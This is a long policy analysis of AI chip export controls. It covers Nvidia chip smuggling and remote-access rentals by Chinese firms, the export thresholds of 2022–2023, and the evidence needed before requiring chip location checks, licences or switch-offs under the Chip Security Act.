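In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions in official and commercial records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts that went through companies without credentials. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia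 to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would contain roughly 440 chips. C4ADS says that its findings almost certainly understate the total, because it counted only chips that the available records explicitly mention. The findings show that small shipments reach China by several routes, but give little indication of the overall volume. An evaluation that looked only for large missing consignments would miss this trade.

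### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

Court cases provide firmer evidence about particular schemes. The chip counts in this table come from Epoch AI, which appears to list the Singapore case as two entries.

| Case | When it became public | Chips allegedly diverted | Notable detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore server fraud | February 2025 | About 15,600 | Three men charged over servers worth $390 million |
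| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | About 1,600 | Two people charged |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | 400 | Four people charged over older A100s |
| Hao Global, Texas | December 2025 | 1,776 | A plea deal supports the claim that the chips reached China |
| Super Micro | March 2026 | About 80,000 | Servers worth $2.5 billion went to a front company |

The Super Micro case is about four times as large as the other four together. The indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the servers ordered for the defendants went there. The Hao Global plea covers less than 2% of the chips in the table, and the claims about most of the rest are still allegations.

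Megaspeed is not in the table because its case rests on reporting rather than charges. According to Bloomberg figures cited by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 might be in China, in storage or somewhere Nvidia did not look. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that four government agencies wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that the Commerce Department did not. Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

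### Whether half of one percent is insignificant

An Nvidia spokesperson put the diversion found in recent court cases at less than half of one percent. The company has softened its language since Huang's denial in 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it now refers to "the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion".

The figure of half of one percent may well be accurate as a share of Nvidia's sales. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case is below that share if total sales exceed $500 billion, as Nvidia's data-centre sales since 2023 probably do. But the figure leaves out smuggling that has not reached a court. Epoch AI's median estimate, which tries to include undetected smuggling, is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, six times as high a percentage.

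Nvidia's sales are also the wrong comparison because export controls are meant to limit what China has. Smuggling that is insignificant to Nvidia's accounts can still be important to China's AI developers. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that China had about 1.2 million without smuggling. If half of one percent of the world total were smuggled into China, those 110,000 H100-equivalents would make up about 8% of China's supply. At the median estimate of smuggling, the share would be about a third, and even at the bottom of the 90% interval it would be about a fifth.

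### The A800 and H800, 2022 to 2023

The American export thresholds of October 2022 show how a hardware rule can fail without anyone breaking it. A chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score, now called total processing performance (TPP), is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second and a score of 4,992.

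The condition on link speed was sensible because training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, so slow links should hamper a big cluster more than a small one. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could escape it with a chip that missed either one. About a month after the rule appeared, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400. In 2023 it cut the H100's link speed from 900 to 400 and called the result the H800. Both chips still had processing scores above the limit.

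How much the H800's slower links hurt a buyer depended on software. Suppose each step of a training run takes 100 milliseconds of computation, plus 15 milliseconds of communication on an H100 or about 34 on an H800. If the chips compute and communicate in turn, a step takes 134 milliseconds on the H800 instead of 115, which a buyer could roughly offset with 16% more chips. If engineers have the chips do both at once, a step can take 100 milliseconds on either chip.

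In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips with reduced link speed, in 2.788 million chip-hours, or less than two months. To work around the slower links, its engineers overlapped communication with computation and assigned some of each chip's processing units to managing the traffic. The total leaves out earlier research and experiments, and there are allegations that DeepSeek also obtained smuggled chips. But the report describes in detail how to train a strong model on H800s.

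BIS published no test of how much slowing the links between chips would delay a training run, and it issued the thresholds as an interim rule that took effect before the public could comment. Engineers could have run a useful test without new hardware by slowing the links in a cluster of A100s, timing several training programs, and then spending a few weeks trying to recover the lost speed.

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the thresholds. It dropped link speed, kept the limit of 4,800 on the processing score, and added a measure of performance relative to chip area, called performance density. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368. For a chip with its performance density, the rule's lower tier began at 2,400. But the H20 could read its memory faster than an H100 can, which matters a great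 deal when a model is generating answers.

Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the US government restricted the chips in April 2025. In processing speed, these H20s equaled only about 220,000 H100s, so buyers paid about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with around $30,000 for an actual H100. They had few lawful alternatives, and they were probably also paying for memory speed, which this comparison does not include.

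The ban on the H20 may have pushed buyers towards smugglers. Before the ban, China was importing H20s equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s a quarter. During the three months of the ban, according to the Financial Times investigation, smugglers brought in chips worth over $1 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly as much computing power as the lost H20 imports, but nobody can calculate how much of the lost supply extra smuggling replaced, because many of the smuggled chips would have arrived anyway and the newspaper had no figure for the three months before the ban.

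### Chips in Malaysia that work for Chinese companies

A chip in Malaysia passes a location check if it is where its owner says it is, even if a company in Beijing is using it over the internet. Chinese companies made extensive use of such remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips as the controls on China tightened. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* says Chinese demand for remote access helped drive the region's boom in data centres.

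For years, renting restricted chips seemed to be legal. BIS ruled in October 2023 that exporters could not send advanced chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May 2026 that this still applied. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could apparently rent them, because BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

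The November 2026 rule is meant to end this. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that companies should not be able to get around the restrictions through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), requires a licence for data centres that serve Chinese companies or customers from other countries under American arms embargoes, even if a data centre starts serving them after the chips arrive. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

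The requirement applies above 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s by National Law Review's calculation. A data centre just below that limit could repeat the final training of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months if it used its chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did. The most capable models now take far more computing power than V3, so the limit could still hold back their developers, but it allows a good deal of useful training.

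The limit applies to each data centre, or to each group of data centres that a network links to work as one, not to the total that a Chinese company rents. A company could use 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 in all, without exceeding the limit at any of them. Slow data exchange between the sites would make it hard to train one large model across them, but the company could run a finished model for its customers at all ten without much difficulty. As in 2022, BIS has chosen a number without publishing a test of how users will adapt to it.

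The rule also leaves gaps on purpose. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts and, according to National Law Review, does not cover data centres inside the United States. If a customer rents chips in an American data centre, American officials can at least inspect the chips and cut the customer off.

BIS relies on paperwork to find out who a data centre's customers are. Sellers must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre will not provide it, the seller must presume that it needs a licence. Hardware controls can help only a little to identify customers. A meter could show how much a group of chips computed, and a classifier might recognise training, but neither would reveal that a customer registered in Singapore was acting for a company in Beijing.

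Lawyers also disagree about whether BIS has the power to restrict these rentals. BIS now says that some of them have been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists this among several "contestable" claims. The Remote Access Security Act, which The Standard lists among the bills under discussion for the defence bill, would give the Commerce Department explicit authority. If neither Congress nor the courts support the agency, Chinese companies may be able to keep renting the chips, which would still pass a location check.

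### What an evaluation has to measure

Counting the chips that a control catches would miss all of this. The total that matters is:

computing power available to restricted users = lawful and domestic chips + smuggled chips + rented computing power

Evaluators need data on each of these parts, in the same unit, from before the control begins. They also need data on the price of smuggled chips and how long buyers wait for them.

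| Measure | What could serve as a baseline | Sign of displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | Estimates of all three parts for the year before the control | The total stays level although smuggling falls |
| Illicit price | Resale price in China divided by the manufacturer's price | The ratio falls because buyers have gone elsewhere |
| Illicit delay | Weeks from order to delivery | Waits shorten as demand falls |
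| Shares of each route | Each part divided by the total | The rented or lawful share rises |

Some baseline figures already exist. Epoch AI says that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and it has made quarterly estimates of smuggling for 2024 and 2025. CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. This suggests that China did not have a severe shortage at the time, though weak demand could also explain the lower prices.

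Rented computing power is the largest gap in the data, because Epoch AI's estimates leave it out. The licence applications due by mid-February 2027 could help fill it if BIS recorded how much computing power each data centre supplies to Chinese companies and published the total. Operators under the limit will not have to apply, so BIS would need to survey them separately.

The choice of unit can also mislead. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their speed at 8-bit operations, which makes an H20 look weaker than it is for running models, a task that also depends on memory speed. An evaluation should therefore report memory speed, which the 2022 export rules overlooked, alongside processing speed.

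The baseline also has to account for other policy changes. A rule published in January allows case-by-case sales of H200-class chips to China, up to half the number shipped to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* reports that Nvidia has limited the share of chips that foreign cloud companies may rent out for Chinese AI. If smuggling falls in 2028, the cause may be a location check, but it may also be one of these measures or greater production by Huawei. Recording the figures every quarter, with the date of each change, would at least show whether smuggling began to fall before the check started.

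### Why fewer detected diversions prove little

The number of diversions that officials detect is the number that happen multiplied by the share they find, so it could fall because fewer happen or because officials find a smaller share. This example starts with 10,000 chips diverted a year and officials finding a quarter of them.

| What happens after the control begins | Chips diverted | Share found | Chips found | Likely effect on the illicit price |
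|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10,000 | 25% | 2,500 | None |
| The control deters smugglers | 5,000 | 25% | 1,250 | Rises |
| Buyers rent abroad instead | 5,000 | 25% | 1,250 | Falls |
| Smugglers hide their shipments better | 10,000 | 12.5% | 1,250 | Changes little |
| The control deters smugglers and finds more of the rest | 5,000 | 50% | 2,500 | Rises |

Detected diversions halve in three of these cases, but the control leaves restricted users clearly worse off in only one of them. The control works best in the last row, yet officials find the same number of chips as before, so a government that judged it by detections would conclude that it had achieved nothing.

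The price smugglers charge helps to tell the cases apart, because it will rise if they face more risk or lose more chips and fall if they lose customers. It is only a rough guide, since a worldwide shortage would raise the price whatever the control did. Evaluators should therefore compare it with what lawful buyers in other countries pay.

Prosecutions are an even worse measure because they come so late. In the Super Micro case, BIS stopped shipments to the front company long before the public learned of the allegations. A fall in indictments in 2028 might therefore reflect what smugglers did in 2026, or how many prosecutors were available.

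Random inspections would show more directly whether smuggling had been deterred or just better hidden, because they do not depend on anyone first suspecting a diversion. Existing estimates are too imprecise to show this. Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025 runs from 189,000 to 1,289,000 H100-equivalents, so smuggling could fall by half from the median of 480,000 and still lie within it. If 3% of exported chips were missing before the control and 1.5% afterwards, inspectors would need to check about 1,530 randomly chosen chips in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need to check more if missing chips tended to come from the same buyers, as they do in most of the alleged cases. The first round of inspections would have to take place before the requirement starts, because inspectors could not determine later how many chips were missing in 2027.

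## How much evidence is enough when waiting has a cost

Attack tests, a pilot and a first round of inspections would probably take a year or more, and smuggling would continue meanwhile. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers took about 280,000 chips to China in 2025. If a location check would stop half of that traffic, and buyers would find other ways to replace half of the chips they lost, a year's delay would give restricted users about 70,000 more chips. But if the government requires a check immediately and it fails, lawful owners pay for it and the smuggling continues. The chip industry and the supporters of the Chip Security Act disagree about which of these mistakes a government should risk.

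### The industry's case for proof first

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes "blanket mandates" for what its president, John Neuffer, calls "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms. He argues that hurried legislation could undermine foreign trust in American chips. In July 2025, the association and other trade groups had asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to hold off. According to Transformer, they first wanted a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process."

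Both parts of that request have some merit. A manufacturer can drop a check that malfunctions if it adopted the check voluntarily, but not if the law requires it. Standards matter because both AMD's and Nvidia's chips would have to respond to landmark servers. If each company signs its replies in its own way, the servers' operators would need several systems and an auditor would struggle to compare error rates.

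Some opponents think even good results from voluntary use would not be enough. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have sound commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look as if Washington controlled it. A buyer who tolerates Nvidia's monitoring might refuse the same software if the law required it. If so, a voluntary trial would underestimate how many buyers a requirement would drive away.

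Waiting also does less harm if other measures can reduce smuggling in the meantime. Hoefer recommends better vetting of customers, closer oversight of resellers, more monitoring of cloud services, and coordinated diplomacy with allies to keep smugglers from rerouting chips through permissive countries. These suggestions are sensible and need little new technology, but Nvidia has resisted some measures of this kind too. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), relaying a report by the news site Semafor, describes a call in January 2026 about the terms for selling H200s to China. Officials wanted sellers to know who their cloud customers were before shipping, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called that a deal-killer. The company also wanted vetting to start at tens of thousands of chips instead of a few thousand. BIS said such discussions with companies are routine.

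### The advocates' Catch-22

The trade groups also demand that the technology be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the groups oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology. Taken literally, the demand is impossible to meet in advance, just as it would be impossible to test a medicine beforehand on everyone who will eventually take it.

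An even stronger argument the advocates could make is that smugglers don't volunteer for trials. *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* (Jacobs) made the same point about the software when it launched, noting that an operator with something to hide can decline to install it. Collecting some of the evidence therefore requires compulsion, although BIS could compel a random sample of licence holders instead of every owner in the world.

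But the fund goes too far when it dismisses any feasibility study as unnecessary delay. Much useful testing is possible between one demonstration on H100s and worldwide deployment. For example, the fund says that signal timing can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). At the speed of light in fibre, that requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, including any time the chip needs to sign it. This is plausible in a city with a landmark server nearby, but much less so on a remote Indonesian island. Tests at a few hundred well-chosen sites would show where the claim holds.

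Nvidia already has some of this evidence from its Fleet Intelligence software, but results for one kind of chip may not apply to another. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software runs on three generations of Nvidia chips but cryptographically attests only the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Good results on Blackwell chips would therefore not show that the software can reliably identify an H100, which belongs to the oldest of the three generations.

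### What Nvidia has said about feasibility

Nvidia's statements about whether it can locate its chips are hard to reconcile. Former congressional staffers, in an account relayed by Freedom Bunker, say the company told them in 2025 that it couldn't be done, and that tracking would take entirely new technology and still be easy to fool. Yet the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

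Representative Bill Foster's unconfirmed account of a private assurance from Nvidia also suggests that chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's representatives responded to his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said he had not asked why the company wasn't using such tools voluntarily.

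In 2025 Foster told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. He has an interest in saying so as a co-sponsor of the bill, but he is well placed to judge, having worked as a particle physicist and designed computer chips, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed with him. Nvidia's later decision to require foreign cloud providers to install location software is even better evidence, because the company can't easily maintain that software it requires is impossible.

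Nvidia's claim that the check is feasible doesn't show that it works. The company's representatives could truthfully say "of course we can do this" about software that places a chip in the right country when its owner is honest, but that a smuggler can fool in a week. Nvidia's reported warning about spoofing is a separate claim, and nobody has publicly tested whether Fleet Intelligence can be spoofed.

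The two sides also seem to have different products in mind when they argue about time, so both can be right. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that a software-based location check could be ready in as little as six months, while critics reply that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years.

### Why a company may not want to find out

A regulator needs to know how quickly each chip signs a reply, how often the software reports lawful chips as being in the wrong country, and where the manufacturer's large customers are. Nvidia can learn all of this more cheaply than anyone else. But publishing nothing is its safest commercial choice, because good results would strengthen the case for a requirement that its trade association opposes, and bad results would reflect badly on a product it now makes some customers use.

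Nvidia's record on chip diversion gives regulators another reason not to rely on its word. A *New York Times* investigation, republished by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, found that only about three dozen of the company's 42,000 employees worked on its global trade compliance team. By the newspaper's analysis, Nvidia had spent more since 2022 on lobbying in Washington than on expanding that team. Nvidia says it had put Megaspeed on a list of blocked customers by the summer of 2025, yet shipping records show more than $800 million of technology containing its chips going to Megaspeed over the next eight months. On 1 December 2026, Jensen Huang told lawmakers that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China, which Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance* describes as a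 reversal of years of denials.

Interests within the industry differ, however. NBC News reported in June 2026 that a group of companies had written in support of the Chip Security Act and disputed the claim that it would hurt American sales abroad. Companies that expect to comply cheaply, or to sell more chips once buyers can prove where the chips are, have a reason to publish good results.

### New Jersey's smart-gun law, 2002 to 2019

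A badly designed requirement can make the problem worse by penalising whoever first proves that a technology is ready. New Jersey did this with smart guns, which fire only for an authorised user. Under a 2002 law, three years after a smart handgun first went on sale anywhere in the United States, dealers in New Jersey would be allowed to sell almost no other kind of handgun. The legislature hoped to create a market for a safer product.

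The first serious attempt to sell a smart gun came in 2014, when Andy Raymond, a dealer in Maryland, announced that he would stock the Armatix iP1, a German pistol that worked only near a matching watch. Gun owners knew that his first sale could start the countdown to restrictions on everyone in New Jersey, and he gave up within about a day after receiving death threats. A California shop linked to the same pistol denied ever offering it. That November, New Jersey's acting attorney general decided that the iP1 would not have started the countdown anyway, because anyone could fire it within ten inches of the watch.

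Smart guns faced other obstacles besides the law. Gun owners had boycotted Smith & Wesson in 2000, before the law existed, partly because the company had agreed to develop smart guns. Many buyers also doubted that the electronics would work in an emergency. But the law gave opponents a strong reason to prevent even one sale, and without sales nobody could learn how the guns performed in ordinary use. In 2019 New Jersey replaced the countdown with a much milder rule that gun shops must stock at least one smart gun once a state commission has approved a model.

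The pistol's later history also supports the case for testing. In 2017 a security researcher who calls himself Plore fired an iP1 without its watch by holding about $15 worth of magnets beside it. If the first sale had started the countdown as the legislature intended, New Jersey might have been close to requiring a technology that a thief could defeat the same way.

The Chip Security Act sets a date instead of waiting for a product, so Nvidia cannot block the requirement by keeping a location check off the market. A weaker incentive to delay remains. The first requirement covers only techniques that are feasible at enactment, so a manufacturer may gain by finishing a better check after that. Commerce could reduce this incentive by offering faster export decisions for chips with a check that an independent auditor has tested. It could also assume the worst about any error rate a company refuses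 to disclose, and send inspectors to the sites concerned at the company's expense.

Pressure can also bring information out. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia announced its worldwide Fleet Intelligence condition just before the congressional hearings. The threat of a law probably did more to spread the software than another year of asking for volunteers would have.

### The debate over evidence-based policy

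Similar disagreements occur across AI policy. Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that scientific evidence should inform AI policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), worried about how people use the idea that evidence should inform policy. They pointed to tobacco in about 1965 and fossil fuels in about 1985, when calls for better evidence helped to delay regulation and protect those industries. If governments demand too much proof, they may neglect the risks that are hardest to study.

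The tobacco comparison only partly fits the dispute over chips. Tobacco companies cast doubt on whether their product caused harm, much as Nvidia denied there was evidence of diversion. Regulators were right not to wait for Nvidia to agree. But the dispute over the Chip Security Act is mostly about the remedy. Proof that smugglers divert chips does not establish that a location check will stop them, and the Clipper chip shows that a government can respond to a real problem with a device that does not work.

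The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks, and list 15 regulatory goals that would do so. For chips, this would mean requiring evidence before requiring the control. Congress could order manufacturers to supply chips and documents to independent testers, and order BIS to run a pilot and publish the error rates. Such a law would be much easier to justify on today's evidence than a worldwide control, because its costs are small and it is useful even if the control fails. It would also address the advocates' complaint that the industry demands evidence it has no intention of producing.

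### The limited period for controls

Another argument for haste is that hardware controls are practical only while a few companies design and make nearly all advanced AI chips. Ansari argues that this period is getting shorter and may last only about as long as developing and widely deploying the strongest controls would take. China is trying to expand its own chip production. A government that waits for perfect evidence could develop an excellent control too late to apply it to most chips.

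Delay takes away a larger share of a control's value when the control takes longer to deploy. If controls were useful only for the next nine years, a circuit that took seven years to become widespread would have two useful years, and a one-year delay would remove half of its value. A software check that could be running in a year would have eight useful years, so the same delay would remove one eighth of its value.

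The limited period is a good reason to fund work on the least developed controls now, but a poor one for requiring them before they are developed. A law cannot require a circuit that nobody has designed, and engineers can test prototypes while they develop them. Ansari reaches much the same conclusion and calls for a research programme with a deadline. A requirement could even shorten the period, if it gave other countries another reason to build their own chips.

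The political opportunity could also disappear. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that this might not last much longer. His warning was premature, since Congress was preparing to tighten the restrictions by December 2026. But supporters who agree to a long review still run the risk that a later government won't want the controls.

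### A decision over four years

Suppose a control has a 60% chance of working, which would gain 10 units a year, and a 40% chance of failing, which would lose 12 units a year. These invented units put national security and harm to lawful owners on the same scale. The government is planning for four years and has three choices.

It can impose the control now, with no way to withdraw it:

(0.6 × 10 × 4) − (0.4 × 12 × 4) = 24 − 19.2 = 4.8

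It can spend 1 unit on a perfect one-year pilot and impose the control only if it works. It then loses the first year's gain but avoids all the losses:

(0.6 × 10 × 3) − 1 = 17

Or it can impose the control now and withdraw it after a year if it fails:

(0.6 × 10 × 4) − (0.4 × 12 × 1) = 24 − 4.8 = 19.2

The next table adds the results if the control has a 90% chance of working.

| Choice | 60% chance of success | 90% chance of success |
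|---|---|---|
| Impose now, with no way back | 4.8 | 31.2 |
| Run a perfect one-year pilot first | 17 | 26 |
| Impose now, withdraw after a year if it fails | 19.2 | 34.8 |

If an irreversible control has a 60% chance of being beneficial, it should wait for the pilot. At 90%, the pilot isn't worth the delay, because the government would give up a year of probable gains to avoid an unlikely loss. A control that the government can withdraw is worth introducing immediately in both cases.

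With a one-year pilot, the comparison depends on one inequality. The government should act now if

chance of success × yearly gain + cost of the pilot > chance of failure × yearly loss × years before withdrawal

The left side is the loss from waiting, and the right side is the loss that waiting prevents. At a 60% chance of success, the left side is 7, and the right side is 19.2 if the control lasts all four years or 4.8 if the government withdraws it after one. The government therefore needs more proof when a failure would do more harm or last longer, and less when each year of delay would mean a greater loss. In this example, an irreversible control needs an 81% chance of success to justify skipping the pilot, while one that the government can withdraw after a year needs only 50%.

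Urgency alone would have to be very great to justify skipping the pilot. If the controls have a 60% chance of success and cannot be reversed, the yearly gain would have to rise from 10 to a little over 30 before introducing them immediately was better than running the pilot first. Someone who thinks smuggling is twice as harmful as the government thinks it is should still want the pilot.

The figure of 19.2 also assumes that officials will notice a failure within a year and act on it. If the chance of that is only 50%, and a failed control otherwise stays for all four years, the value of immediate introduction falls to 12, below the pilot's 17. Immediate introduction is the better choice only if officials have at least about an 85% chance of withdrawing a failed control on time. That is a demanding standard for a government that took more than 15 years to relax its satellite rules. A clause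 that permits withdrawal is of little use if nobody measures the error rates or has a duty to act on them.

Real pilots are imperfect too. Suppose 90% of good controls pass the pilot, but so do 20% of bad ones, and the government can't withdraw a control after approving it. The pilot is then worth 12.3, still far more than the 4.8 from acting immediately. But a pilot that every control passes is worth only 2.6, because it takes a year, requires a fee, and gives the government no new information. Both the industry and the advocates would be right to object to it.

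### Three controls compared

The same method gives very different answers for a software location check, an operating licence and a switch-off built into the chip. In the next table, each control produces 10 units of benefit a year if it works, and a one-year pilot costs 1 unit. The losses are guesses. They reflect that a location check mainly causes paperwork when it fails, while the other two can stop a data centre.

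| Control | Yearly loss if it fails | Years before withdrawal | Total loss | Chance of success needed to skip the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software location check | 4 | 1 | 4 | 21% |
| Operating licence enforced by firmware | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 73% |
| Built-in switch-off | 60 | 4 | 240 | 96% |

A software location check needs little evidence before it is required, and there is probably enough already. Nvidia can install similar software on many machines, an update can remove it, and officials can investigate an alarm before doing anything drastic. It would be reasonable to require the check soon in a few high-risk countries and collect the missing evidence while it runs, if independent testers first confirm that it can't stop or expose lawful chips.

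The Semiconductor Industry Association's warning about trust is the best argument against this. Removing the software would not bring back buyers who had already left. If the loss from their distrust continued at 4 units a year for all four years, it would total 16, and the threshold would rise from 21% to 58%. Evidence about buyers' reactions therefore matters more to this decision than another demonstration that the check is feasible. Starting in a few countries would limit how many buyers a mistake could affect.

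The licence requirement that Foster plans to propose is riskier than a location check. He told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting. The manufacturer could withdraw such a control with another update, but a week of malfunctions might do more damage than a location check would in years. The table's threshold of 73% is hard to justify for a system that nobody has run on a large number of chips.

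A trial could gather that evidence with little risk. Chips would request and check their licences as usual and record each time they would have stopped, but keep working. If 10,000 lawful chips recorded 40 wrongful stops in a year, the manufacturer could find the causes before any customer lost a day's work. The trial would not show what a thief could do with stolen signing keys, so the attack tests would still be necessary. But the possible losses would be close to those of a location check, so a government could start the trial just as early.

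A built-in switch-off needs near certainty because a faulty circuit lasts as long as the chip. Nobody has manufactured the leading design, so nobody can reasonably claim a 96% chance that it would work. Waiting for proof would also do little harm here. If the first chips with the circuit could not go on sale for three years, a year spent attacking prototypes during that time would not delay them.

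People who expect AI to become extremely dangerous within a few years will object to the table's figure for the gain. Rehman complains that some of the Act's deadlines fall later than she expects very powerful AI to arrive. If a working switch-off prevented a catastrophe and was worth 1,000 units a year instead of 10, the required chance of success would fall from 96% to about 19%. That reasoning is sound if the larger figure is right. But a legal duty would not deliver the circuit before engineers could finish it, so someone who believes the larger figure should want governments to fund prototypes and attack tests immediately, with far more than the few million dollars now on offer.
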